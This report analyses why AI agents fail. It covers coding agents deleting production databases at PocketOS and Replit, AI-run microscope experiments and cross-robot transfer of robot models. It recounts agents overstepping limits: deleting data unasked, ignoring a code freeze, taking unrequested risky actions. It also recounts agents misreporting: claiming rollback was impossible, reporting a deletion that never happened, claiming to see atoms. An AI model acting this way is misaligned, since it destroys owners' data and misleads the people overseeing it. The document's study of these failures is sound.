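The most important fact, what the volume contained, was private. Abdelwahab calls it a production volume, meaning it belonged to the live system. Neither he nor Crane explains whether staging used the same volume, in which case the agent would have misunderstood how the environments were connected, or whether the agent picked the wrong identifier and confused two separate disks. Looking up the identifier before deleting anything would probably have revealed either mistake.

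### The agent's explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. This fits the theory that missing local knowledge caused the accident, but it is weak evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. By then, the conversation included the result of the deletion and a question from the owner of the lost data.

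Part of the explanation could be checked against a log of the agent's commands. The log would show whether the agent looked up the volume or opened the documentation, but not whether it guessed that the volume belonged to staging or never considered that it might not.

The answer is better evidence that the model knew the correct procedure, since it could list the checks it should have made. Knowing the outcome makes such a list easier to write, and the agent's instructions may have contained part of it. But the list suggests that the agent knew the general rule of finding out what is on a disk before erasing it. Demonstrations by careful administrators might make agents follow this rule more consistently.

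Agents can also be wrong about what they have done. danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, reported that Railway's own agent said it had erased a database volume because the volume might be corrupted. Railway's automated support replied that the user's screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", so the system had never carried it out. If the reply is right, the agent reported a deletion that never happened.

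### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, had a similar experience in July 2025 while trying out Replit, a platform whose agent writes software from instructions in ordinary language. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was not supposed to change anything in the live system. According to SFist (2025), the agent said it had also ignored a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

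Missing knowledge explains less in this case. An agent that didn't know which database was live could still have obeyed the freeze by changing nothing. A wrong belief may have contributed, because the agent later said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. If it took the empty results to mean that the database was empty, it might have thought there was no data to lose, but the freeze applied to empty databases too.

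The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back to an earlier version. LatestLY reproduces his post reporting that the rollback worked, and The Stack quotes a description of the feature that says it includes database changes. So the agent was wrong about a feature of its own platform, Replit, and Lemkin might have given up on data that he could still recover. This is another reason to distrust the agent's account of its own motives, including its statement, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it "panicked instead of thinking".

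Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from production and that this should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. His response suggests that the freeze had been only an instruction, which the software did not enforce. Masad also promised a refund and, according to NDTV, a postmortem.

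### Weighing the causes

The table compares the evidence for five possible causes.

| Possible cause | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing local knowledge | Plausible: the agent said it took the volume for a staging one | Weak: the freeze covered every database |
| Failure to check | Strong, if the agent's account of what it did is accurate | Strong: the agent didn't show the change first |
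| Disregard of instructions | Mixed: nobody asked for a deletion, but the clearest rule was about something else | Strong: the freeze and a standing instruction both applied |
| Excessive permissions | Strong: a token made for managing domains could delete a live volume | Strong: an agent in development could change live data |
| Interface design | Strong: immediate deletion, no confirmation, backups on the same volume | Moderate: apparently nothing enforced the freeze |

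Crane argues that the PocketOS agent broke explicit safety rules, but the rule the agent quoted in most detail prohibits destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. A sensible agent would apply the reason for the rule more widely, and another rule apparently told it never to guess, but the violation is still less clear than ignoring a freeze on all changes. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Deleting the volume would have exceeded its task even if the volume had held only test data, so missing knowledge can't fully explain its behaviour.

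Railway's interface probably affected the outcome more than the agent's choice did. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. The report from danniel-porto suggests how much the interface can matter. Railway's own agent holds destructive changes for the user to review, so a mistaken deletion there could apparently do no damage.

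Each side also has an interest in its version of events. Crane had contacted lawyers and mostly blames Railway and Cursor. Railway acknowledges faults in its API but attributes the wrong step to the agent. Leib reports that ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when the data came back. According to a reply in *Critical incident*, a forum thread about a different accident, Cursor's protection for files outside a project does not cover terminal commands. The PocketOS agent also used a terminal command, but the reply doesn't establish which of Cursor's protections were active when it did.

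These causes can't be given shares of the blame that add up to 100%, because at PocketOS a quick check, a token with narrower permissions or a delayed deletion might each have prevented the harm on its own. Even when a data gap is one of several necessary conditions for an accident, closing it may not be the best way to prevent the next one.

### Separating the causes by experiment

Researchers could test these explanations in a copy of such a system that contains only invented data. The copy would include a staging task, a credential that doesn't match and a powerful token in an unrelated file. Researchers would have to run the agent many times, because a model can act differently in identical situations, and then change one condition at a time.

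Researchers could test for missing knowledge by telling the agent which volume holds the live data. Suppose the agent deletes that volume in 20 of 100 runs without this information. If it deletes the volume in only one of 100 runs with the information, missing knowledge was a major cause. If it still deletes the volume in 18, it would mostly have done so anyway. To test for failure to check, researchers could leave the information out of the instructions but make it available through a harmless command, then count how often the agent runs that command before deleting anything. They could also add an explicit ban on deletions, keeping everything else the same, to measure how reliably the agent follows instructions.

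Narrower tokens and delayed deletions might not change how often the agent tries to delete the live volume, but they should reduce how often it succeeds or how much damage lasts. Researchers testing them would therefore need to count attempts and harm separately. Wang's experiment on lost payment replies varied the interface in a similar way.

The copy should also come in a common layout and an unusual one, because good results in the common layout could hide dangerous behaviour. If staging has its own disk, an agent that deletes the disk without checking whether it is shared may complete the task and get full marks. The same deletion would destroy live data if staging and production shared a disk. For a simulated power grid, researchers could vary which lines are out of service and count overloads separately from unfinished tasks.

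Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* describes a February 2026 preprint in which researchers from American universities, including MIT, Harvard and Stanford, gave agents access to file systems, email and other online accounts. Some agents reportedly took destructive system-level actions. This is evidence that agents can take such actions, but a data-gap explanation also predicts that they do more harm in unfamiliar configurations than in familiar ones.

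### Why incident reports give no accident rate

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of opportunities for one. Incident reports give an incomplete count of accidents and no count of opportunities, such as the number of times agents had access to a live database. To show that data gaps make accidents more likely, researchers would need both numbers for unfamiliar and familiar configurations:

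$$\text{relative risk}=\frac{a_u/n_u}{a_f/n_f}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of accidents, $n$ is the number of opportunities, and the subscripts $u$ and $f$ stand for unfamiliar and familiar configurations. Suppose a database contains ten accidents, two of them in unfamiliar configurations. If 5% of agents' work takes place in unfamiliar configurations, they are 4.75 times as dangerous as familiar ones. If the share is 40%, they are less than half as dangerous, even though the ten reports are the same.

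The count of accidents is also unreliable. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, but a deletion that an engineer reverses from a backup may never become public. A database based on users' descriptions might also include danniel-porto's report of an erased volume, even though the volume was probably never erased.

Incident records can be inaccurate even for well-known cases. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, mentions significant data loss but not the recovery. It also lists real estate among the affected industries, although PocketOS mainly serves car rental firms.

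Cloud platforms could produce better figures because they handle every request. Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions agents make and how many their owners reverse in that time. The share reversed would be only a rough measure of mistakes, since people also change their minds about deletions they intended. But it would include errors that never became news.

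## Laboratory instruments with hidden physical states

The most important fact about a laboratory instrument may not be recorded in any computer, whereas Railway can look up which volume an agent deleted. The sharpness of a microscope's tip and the condition of its motor are hidden states, and the agent's actions can change them.

### What papers and manuals leave out

An instrument's manual explains what each control does, and a research paper lists the settings that produced the published result. An experienced operator also knows how the instrument drifts during a long session, what a bad reading looks like, and when to stop adjusting and start again. Papers rarely have room for the failed images that came before a good one, and a manufacturer can't describe the quirks of every machine it has sold.

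Some of this knowledge is also hard to put into words. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) described judging problems by sight, touch and smell. One said that some laboratory tasks happen only once, so it isn't worth training an AI system to do them. Notebooks preserve part of what scientists know. *Notes2Skills* (2026) turns them into instructions for agents, recording how sure the scientist was, but does not claim to recover expertise that nobody wrote down.

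An instrument's own files can also leave out what the operator tried and why. Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FAIR Data*, analysed about 118,000 records from an atomic force microscope, which senses a surface with a fine tip on a flexible arm. In sessions that people appeared to be running by hand, 18.8% of the records were retries, in which the operator repeated an image with different settings, and these took up 31.8% of the measuring time. Before each retry, the operator had probably judged that the last image wasn't good enough, but the files don't record that judgement or the reason for it. They also omit failed operations and settings that the operator tried without saving an image.

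The files also don't identify the tip in use. One of the microscope's resonance frequencies at first seemed to depend on temperature, but the relation almost disappeared once Kalinin and colleagues split the data into groups that reflected the state of the tip and its contact with the surface. A model trained on these files could learn which settings people saved without learning how they recognised a bad image, and it might also learn a false rule about drift.

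### A microscope with an unseen tip

*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a job that depends heavily on this kind of knowledge. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre or less above a conducting surface. A small voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and the current falls roughly tenfold for every extra tenth of a nanometre. As the tip scans the surface, a feedback loop moves it up and down to keep the current constant, and the record of the tip's height forms an image.

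Most of the current flows through the few atoms at the end of the tip, called the apex. A single sharp apex can produce an image of individual atoms. Two apexes make features appear twice, and a loose cluster of atoms causes streaks. The control software displays the voltage, current and scan position, but it can't show the apex. The operator has to infer its shape from the images, but dirt on the surface can also cause streaks.

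Before taking measurements, the operator often has to reshape the apex by applying short voltage pulses or pressing the tip into the surface in a controlled way. This process, called tip conditioning, can take hours. A pulse or a press can sharpen the apex, blunt it or pick up a cluster of atoms, and nobody can predict which. Cheng and colleagues use the term action-outcome uncertainty for situations like this, in which an action can change a system unpredictably and only later measurements show the result.

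### An apprenticeship and two unassisted runs

Cheng and colleagues connected language models to a microscope that operates at 4.5 kelvin, with tungsten tips and an iron telluride crystal. Their harness, Quailbot, let an agent read and change settings and run named actions. After each change, Quailbot returned related measurements, such as the latest part of an image.

A human expert first taught the agent as they might teach a new student. The agent had to ask permission for each action at the start and gained more freedom later. The expert showed it how to pulse the tip, how to "shake" it by pressing it repeatedly into the surface, and how to distinguish dirt from faults in the tip. Some lessons concerned effects that weren't obvious from the readings. During a supervised run, the agent raised the shaking strength gradually, which made each shake last far longer than it had planned, and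 the expert had to correct it.

The agent kept what it learned as written notes in its memory, which had 40 entries by the end of the experiments. One was about a sequence of motor movements that was safe on this sample but dangerous on another, the kind of fact a manual is unlikely to contain.

In two later runs, the agent received only a task prompt from humans. Before the first run, the researchers deliberately spoiled the tip, so that it had a double apex and couldn't resolve atoms. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol restored it in 70.8 minutes. The agent chose a gentler shake than the expert had taught it, with one feedback setting limited to a tenth of the usual value. It withdrew the tip when a partial scan showed a bump rising towards it, and moved further away when a supposedly clean area turned out to contain debris.

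For the other run, Cheng and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and a different tip. The motor that moves the tip over longer distances had jammed, and the agent was told this in the prompt. It made four moves of 200 to 500 steps and checked the result each time, whereas all the moves in the GPT-5.6 Sol run had been longer than 1,000 steps. The Claude agent finished in 116 minutes of active operation.

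A human expert inspected the final images instead of relying on the agents' reports. Cheng and colleagues also calculated a score from each image's Fourier transform, which separates the image into repeating patterns. The regular rows of atoms in the crystal should produce four sharp peaks. With $S_i$ as the strength of peak $i$, $B$ as the median strength of the background and $D$ as a measure of the background's spread, the score is

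$$\mathrm{BraggZ}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{S_i-B}{D}.$$

A higher score means the atomic pattern stands out more clearly. GPT-5.6 Sol's run raised the score from 20.7 to 295.4, and Claude's ended at 79.5. The score has no fixed pass mark, but the expert accepted both tips as ready for measurement.

GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model, then received the same prompt as Claude, with the motor still jammed. It began with moves of 200 and 500 steps but soon went back to repeated moves of 1,000 to 3,000. It made no other adjustment for the jam and never produced a usable tip. One run per model is too few to measure how much more reliable the stronger models are, but this run shows that a written warning isn't always enough, even when it describes the exact fault.

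The two successes suggest that a brief period of teaching can make up for much of what published data lack. Researchers would need to run the same models without the teaching to find out how much it contributed.

### Identical pulses with opposite results

During the run with the jammed motor, Claude twice moved the tip 216 nanometres away, applied a pulse of 5 volts for 1 millisecond, and returned to scan the same area. After the first pulse, the tip had a cluster with several apexes. The second pulse sharpened the tip.

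Recordings of a thousand more pulses would help an agent estimate how often a pulse works, but wouldn't let it predict the result of the next one. Suppose each pulse has a 30% chance of leaving a good tip, whatever the tip was like before. An agent that scans after every pulse and stops at the first good image needs 3.3 pulses on average. An agent that applies ten pulses without scanning ends up with a good tip only 30% of the time, because the result depends only on the last pulse. More demonstrations of how to send the pulse command would not help either agent, since both can already do it. Demonstrations are more useful for teaching an agent to scan after each pulse and to recognise a good image.

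The pulses were identical, but the second acted on a tip whose apex the first had altered. Some of the apparent randomness might become predictable if someone could see the atoms at the apex, so part of this uncertainty may be due to a missing sensor.

The damage from the first pulse was reversible, and the main loss was time. The same approach would be unacceptable if a bad result could destroy the only sample.

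### A bent tip, a dirty surface and a jammed motor

Cheng and colleagues also tested the agent on a fault its training hadn't covered. They deliberately bent a tip and loaded it without telling the agent. Early on, the agent reported that it could see the atomic pattern, but the operator rejected this claim. The agent kept working until it had a stable tip over a clean area, but the tip still couldn't resolve the atoms.

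The clues were jumps in the current to 3 nanoamperes. Such jumps normally suggest that the tip has touched the sample, but these occurred over a smooth part of the surface. The agent noticed them and suggested that the tip had a second apex, but it never worked out that the tip was bent. It stopped after trying every conditioning procedure it had. The operator then took over but couldn't restore full resolution either. The best image scored 46.0 and showed the atomic pattern in only one direction.

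When the agent had a fresh, straight tip, it judged that the tip had improved, but every area it could reach was full of impurities. After 222 minutes, it gave up and suggested replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead rotated the sample holder by 120 degrees, which exposed a new region. The agent then finished in 29 minutes with one mild shake and no pulses. The tip may therefore have been nearly ready all along, and replacing it would not have removed the impurities.

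The agent also misunderstood the motor jam when it first happened, before anyone had disclosed it. It guessed that the motor had carried the tip off the crystal and onto the surrounding glue, so it commanded longer moves. It recognised only later that it couldn't infer how far the tip had gone from the number of steps it had commanded.

The operator told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common remedy. The agent then issued three commands of 2,000 steps each in the same direction. A later comparison of images showed that these 6,000 steps had moved the tip about 6.5 nanometres, roughly the width of 20 atoms. The agent eventually produced a tip that passed the expert's inspection, but it could have checked after the first 2,000 steps and discovered much sooner that the motor was barely moving.

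### Missing data, sensors or controls

More human data would have helped with only some of these problems. The table compares what the agent lacked in each case.

| Problem | Knowledge | Sensors | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakes that lasted too long | Didn't know how the gradual increase would affect them | Readings didn't make the effect obvious | Adequate |
| Bent tip | May not have considered a bend | No direct view of the tip | Couldn't replace the tip |
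| Dirty surface | Didn't suggest rotating the sample | Images showed the dirt | Couldn't rotate the sample |
| Undisclosed jam | Didn't consider a jam | No direct reading of distance | Couldn't raise the drive voltage |
| 6,000 steps after disclosure | Knew about the jam | Could have compared images | Could have made shorter moves |

The bent tip is the best evidence that the agent lacked a sensor, because an ordinary optical microscope showed the bend clearly. Recordings of other operators dealing with bent tips might have helped the agent suspect one, but Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the agent's measurements were enough to identify the bend with certainty. The operator knew about the bend and still couldn't restore the tip, so a correct diagnosis would mainly have saved time.

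The drive voltage was available in the software, but the researchers had disabled it for safety. Giving an agent more controls could therefore prevent some failures but create new ways to damage the instrument. For the dirty surface, the agent could have asked a person to rotate the sample if it had known that this was an option.

After the operator disclosed the jam, missing data no longer explained the agent's behaviour. The agent had reason to hope that the higher voltage had fixed the motor, but it also had a way to check. A useful experiment would give experienced operators only the agent's measurements and controls. If they also failed, the main problem would be the interface, not a lack of human knowledge. If they succeeded, researchers could teach the agent what they did and see whether it improved.

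### Recognising a bad reading

*Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which the evidence was available from the beginning. An agent studied defects in diamond that respond to microwaves at a particular frequency, called a resonance. Its notes included a warning not to treat a successful curve fit as proof that a resonance existed. The agent applied this warning too broadly and avoided using the fit even to estimate the frequency. It used the lowest measured point instead, which could leave a small calibration error that affected later measurements. The agent needed human advice to recognise the problem.

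The researchers then gave newer and older models the records from five points in the project, without the later advice. At each model's best reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 identified the possible calibration error in 20 of 100 runs, GPT-5.5 in 34 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 55. Every model received the same records, so better models can reduce this kind of failure without new demonstrations or sensors.

More reasoning did not always help. In another test, the models had to decide whether a measurement contained a resonance. Given only the data and a description of the microwave pulses, GPT-5.5 at its lowest reasoning setting reported a resonance in 14.8% of the measurements that had none. At its highest setting, it did so in 53.2%. When the prompt required the models to calculate the expected signal first, the false alarm rate stayed at or below 3.7% for all three. An agent can therefore sometimes use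 physics to work out what a real signal should look like, even without examples of bad ones.

Software can also make a bad reading easier to recognise. *AIMS* (Qiu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for a sample after cooling has shifted the microscope's tip. Its software gives an estimated position and a measure of uncertainty. In a test on a marked chip, one estimate was clearly wrong, but its uncertainty was high. The agent flagged it and correctly explained that the tip had pulled back after meeting debris. The agent that met the undisclosed jam had no comparable warning about its position.

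### Answering questions and operating equipment

AFMBench, an earlier benchmark for atomic force microscopes, compared several models on a wider range of tasks. It first appeared in January 2025, and Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*. Its 100 tasks, which agents carry out on a real microscope, range from changing a setting to taking an image and calculating the friction of the surface. Each model tried every task three times.

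GPT-4o did best, completing 65% of the tasks. It completed 88.3% of the tasks that depended only on the instrument's documentation, but only 33.3% of those that involved just analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led earlier tests on materials science questions, yet it failed 51.6% of its attempts on AFMBench, compared with 29% for GPT-4o. Mandal and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a field does not translate into the ability to run its experiments.

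The error analysis suggests a narrower explanation. Claude's most common mistake, in 28.3% of attempts, was confusing two specialised agents, sending a job to the one that runs the microscope when it should have gone to the one that analyses data, or the reverse. GPT-4o's most common mistake was writing faulty code. Neither mistake comes mainly from a lack of unwritten knowledge about microscopes. The result still shows that a good score on written questions is weak evidence that a model can operate equipment.

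Agents also did things nobody had asked for, which Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking". When GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, the flexible arm that holds the tip, it also moved the tip in ways the researchers considered potentially risky. It failed to follow instructions in 5.7% of its attempts. Mandal and colleagues suggest that the models may act from memory in such cases. If so, more recordings of familiar routines could make the problem worse.

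All four models tested in AFMBench, which also included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3, are now obsolete. The 2026 agents completed a much longer job on a different kind of microscope, so the 65% is weak evidence of what current models can do. It is still unclear how well tests predict performance on new tasks. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) tested 105 agent set-ups on an X-ray microscope made by their employer, Zeiss, and used the results to train a statistical model to predict which runs would pass.

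They measured its accuracy by how often it ranked a passing run above a failing one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.78 for new set-ups on familiar tests, but only 0.55 for tests it hadn't seen. A laboratory can therefore use such tests to check an agent on known tasks, but they may not identify the best set-up for a new task.

In the same study, a simple agent without access to the collection of procedures and operating guidance did about as well on the standard tests as the best set-up, which had access to part of it. Local knowledge may still be useful. Johnson and Abshire found movement and imaging geometry fairly reliable because dedicated software did those calculations and already accounted for the instrument's calibration. Finding defects was less reliable because the agent had to write new analysis code each time. *PACE-SIMS* (2026), which describes an agent for a chemical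 analysis instrument, likewise requires each laboratory to write and check its own control software, safety bounds and local knowledge.

### Damage in chemistry and biology laboratories

In chemistry and biology laboratories, a wrong action can spill a hazardous liquid or use up an irreplaceable sample. But documented cases from 2026 of language-model agents causing physical damage in these laboratories are hard to find. Most research describes possible failures or tests agents' ability to handle them.

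*Safe-SDL* (2026) gives a second-hand account of an AI-directed synthesis that made both the intended compound and an unexpected by-product with the same mass. The standard mass measurement couldn't distinguish them, so the system treated the step as successful, continued, and ended up with a complex mixture instead of the product. The main result was a failed experiment, but the same error could be dangerous if a later step reacted violently with the by-product. The system needed a different measurement, because more examples of successful syntheses would not let this one separate two compounds of equal mass.

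Repeating an unfinished step can also cause errors. If a robot stops while adding a reagent, starting again may add too much. This resembles the lost payment reply in Wang's experiment, except that numbering the doses wouldn't stop a duplicate from taking effect. *BioAgent* (2026) therefore uses the current state of the experiment to decide whether the robot may retry a step or must first restore the conditions that step requires. *Words to World* (2026) includes a biology test in which the agent sees camera images but not the true contents of the containers or the schedule of possible faults. After an uncertain result, the agent has to look again before retrying.

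*LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark on robot failures in chemistry laboratories, has separate measures for whether the robot completed an operation and how serious any error was. Its severity scale covers spills, collisions and equipment damage. Like a collection of incident reports, it can't be used to calculate an accident rate.

The lack of documented damage is only weak evidence that these agents are safe, because a broken part or a ruined sample, like a deleted database, may never be reported publicly. Kalinin and colleagues recommend that instruments record aborted measurements, warnings, safety stops and recoveries, along with whether a person or an agent was in control.

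## New robot bodies

The microscope agents sent commands to software that could already drive the motors. Many robots instead run a vision-language-action model, which produces the movements itself. The model has to suit the robot's embodiment, meaning its joints, gripper, sensors and how it turns commands into movement. People may have recorded thousands of demonstrations of folding a towel, but none on the arm that has to fold it.

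### From images and words to movement

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its larger part is a vision-language model with four billion parameters, which was trained on images and text before it was trained on robot data. It converts images from up to four cameras into tokens and combines them with the instruction and the measured joint positions. A smaller part, the action expert, uses the result to produce 50 commands at once, enough for one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the model produces another 50 from new images.

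The action expert starts with random numbers and turns them into commands in a few steps, using a method called flow matching. Let $y$ be a recorded command, $\varepsilon$ a random number and $s$ a value between 0 and 1. During training, the model receives the mixture

$$x_s=(1-s)\,\varepsilon+s\,y$$

along with the images and instruction, and learns to predict $y-\varepsilon$, the direction from the random number to the command. If the command is 4 and the random number is −1, the direction is 5. A robot at work has no recorded command, so the model starts from a random number and follows its own predictions. If they were perfect, five steps of one fifth each would lead from −1 to 4. The predictions depend on the recordings, so the model tends to produce commands that people used when things looked similar.

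The vision-language model learns from Internet pictures and text what a towel is, where its corners are and what a folded one looks like. This data doesn't include the commands a particular arm needs to pick up a corner. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites the roboticist Ken Goldberg's argument that robotics has no Internet-scale supply of observations paired with motor commands.

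How far a command moves the gripper depends partly on the length of the arm. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reach of two research arms as 1.21 metres for the Franka Panda and 0.76 metres for the OpenYAM. If both arms are stretched out straight and turned 10 degrees at the base, the Franka's gripper travels about 21 centimetres and the OpenYAM's about 13.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by having the model specify how the gripper should move and letting separate software work out the joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics. But models with a shared format for gripper commands still rarely work on new robots, as Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAP*. Ai and colleagues found no clear advantage for gripper commands over joint commands when they moved earlier models between robots.

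### What carries over and what remains to be done

Domae and colleagues use the term "embodiment gap" for the difference between what robots can share and what a particular robot can execute. The idea of folding a towel in half and the ability to find a corner in an image carry over to any robot, and the cloth should move in much the same way whichever robot folds it. The best way to grip the corner depends more on the robot's body, because a five-fingered hand can pinch cloth in ways that two flat jaws can't.

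Someone then has to connect the plan to skills the robot has and make sure its controller interprets the model's outputs correctly. The robot also needs to hold the towel without pulling too hard, and to stop safely and recover if it drops it. Domae and colleagues point out that two systems with the same success rate may have needed very different amounts of this work.

Three researchers independently classified 21 systems or groups of methods by what each one shares between robots and where most of the remaining work lies. In 16 cases, all three agreed on what was shared, but they agreed on where most of the remaining work lay in only 10. Most disagreements were about whether the main difficulty was matching the controller or handling contact.

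After the researchers settled these disagreements, none of the 21 entries had safety and recovery as its main remaining work. Domae and colleagues conclude that safe stopping and recovery have not yet become a central research aim, and warn that this does not mean the problem is solved. The classification may have contributed to this result, since each entry gets only one category. A method that still can't reliably hold a towel belongs under contact, even if nobody has considered how the robot should stop.

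### Three meanings of zero-shot transfer

Zero-shot transfer means handling a new combination of task and robot without further training, but researchers differ in what they count as new. The whole robot may be new to the model, or only the gripper, as when developers put a five-fingered hand on an arm that the model already controls. Sometimes the model has trained on both the task and the robot, but never together. For example, a model that has folded shirts with one robot and packed bags with another may have to fold shirts with the second.

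In the shirt example, the model already has recordings of how the second robot responds to commands. Success there shows the model can combine two things it has learned, but is weak evidence that it could control an arm it has never encountered. With an entirely new robot, developers also can't measure demonstrator action coverage in advance, because they have no demonstrations on that robot to compare the policy with.

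*HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both a new robot and a new pairing of task and robot. In the pairing test, the model transferred five tasks from an arm called Piper to another called Piper-X, with average progress of 63.28%. Both arms were in the training data, so only the pairing was new. Progress gives credit for partly finished tasks, so it is a more generous measure than success rate.

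The model adapted efficiently, but not zero-shot, to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot absent from pretraining. After Lin and colleagues trained it further on a limited set of demonstrations for this robot, it averaged 70.24% progress on three tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model.

Some differences between robots are only a matter of notation. The files that describe robots may assign different axes to joints that move in the same way, so the same number can mean different motions in two data sets. Lin and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of 15 kinds of robot so that every rotating joint turns about the same local axis. This doesn't change how the robots move, but it gives the model a consistent format, much as coordinates for a Sokoban board did for the small models.

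### Movements described in words

Zha and colleagues suspected that ordinary robot training damages what a vision-language model has already learned. Developers often train the model to predict movement codes that mean nothing in ordinary language. Language-Action Pre-training (LAP) uses short phrases instead. If a recording shows the gripper moving 5 centimetres forward and 2 to the right, a program writes "move forward 5 cm" and "move right 2 cm", so nobody has to label the recordings by hand. The phrases describe the total movement over a short period, rounded to whole centimetres.

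The training minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ measures how badly the vision-language model predicts the phrases, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}$ measures the action expert's errors in flow matching, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Zha and colleagues prevent the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language model, which therefore learns about movement only through language. When the robot is working, only the action expert produces output. The robot never writes out the phrases, which would be too slow, but it benefits from what the vision-language model learned by predicting them.

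To isolate the effect of the phrases, Zha and colleagues trained three comparison models with the same architecture and data. One learned compressed movement codes, as π0.5 does. In another, the vision-language model was not trained on movements. The last represented movements as strings of digits.

They tested all of these on a robot from the training data and on three set-ups new to the models. The familiar robot was the standard station of DROID, a large collection of recordings made with a Franka arm. The new set-ups were a YAM arm, a Kinova arm, and a Franka arm with a different gripper and wrist camera. Zha and colleagues call all three unseen robots, although the third used a familiar arm. Each model attempted two tasks on each robot, 20 times per task, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The tasks included sorting objects into a basket, pulling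 a tissue from a box and pouring out a bowl.

LAP succeeded in more than 50% of trials on the new set-ups, about twice the rate of the best comparison model. On the familiar robot, it was about 15 percentage points ahead of the models trained with movement codes or without movement training. Because the design was matched, this is good evidence that how developers describe actions affects transfer, even when the amount of robot data stays the same.

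Five publicly available models, including two versions of π0.5, failed every trial on the new set-ups. Four of them also achieved almost nothing on the familiar robot, so their failures are not strong evidence of a data gap. The fifth, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, did about as well as LAP on the familiar robot, so only its failure clearly came with the change of body.

LAP's advantage in predicting movements was much smaller than its advantage in success. On recordings from unseen robots, its average error was 0.151, compared with 0.168 for the model trained with movement codes and 0.189 for the one without movement training. Average error is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on a new robot, probably because a small error can make a gripper close beside an object instead of on it.

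Each task had 20 trials, so the results for single tasks are imprecise. Ten successes would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 73%. The average over all 120 trials on the new set-ups is more reliable. All the robots were single arms, and Zha and colleagues did not test very fast or precise work. Harder tasks still required demonstrations on the new robot. After 20 demonstrations on the YAM arm, LAP reached about 50% progress at hanging a roll of tape on a rack, while the comparison models needed about 2.5 times as many demonstrations to get that far.

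Other groups have since had less success with LAP. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) reports success rates of 29% to 31% on three bodies that LAP hadn't trained on. Fan and colleagues recorded no successes in 20 trials on an OpenYAM arm with an unusual fine-tipped gripper. Piseno and colleagues had to write some of the control software because the original code for other robots wasn't public, which may have put LAP at a disadvantage. Still, LAP's success rate above 50% may not hold for other grippers and tasks.

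### Folding shirts on another robot

Physical Intelligence recorded most of its laundry folding on small two-armed robots and none on its larger robot with two UR5e industrial arms. But π0.7's training data included the larger robot doing other tasks, so only the combination of robot and task was new.

The test was still difficult because the UR5e arms are longer and much heavier than the small robot's, stand at the sides of the table and have different grippers. On the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 used a vertical grasp, which suits the longer arms better. It could not have found this grasp by copying the movements in the folding recordings.

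π0.7 folded the shirt successfully in 80% of trials, with average progress of 85.6%. It had help from a second model that generates pictures of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. This second model began as an image generator trained on web data, and further training included robot recordings and videos of people. π0.7 then has to find the movements that lead from the present view to the generated one. Internet data can therefore help a robot with more than recognising a shirt, because they also help to predict what a good grasp should look like. Turning that picture into commands still depends on recordings from robots.

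For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten human operators to fold a shirt by remotely controlling the same UR5e robot. The operators averaged 375 hours of experience with the company's robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. Each had three attempts and no practice. Together they achieved 80.6% success and 90.9% progress. The success rate isn't possible with exactly 30 trials, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

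π0.7 came close to matching experienced operators, which is a demanding standard, but these were the operators' first attempts on a robot that Ai and colleagues describe as hard to control precisely. They might have done much better with a day's practice. The result supports the claim that π0.7 can match a skilled person's first attempts at this pairing, but it doesn't show that demonstrations on the UR5e wouldn't have helped.

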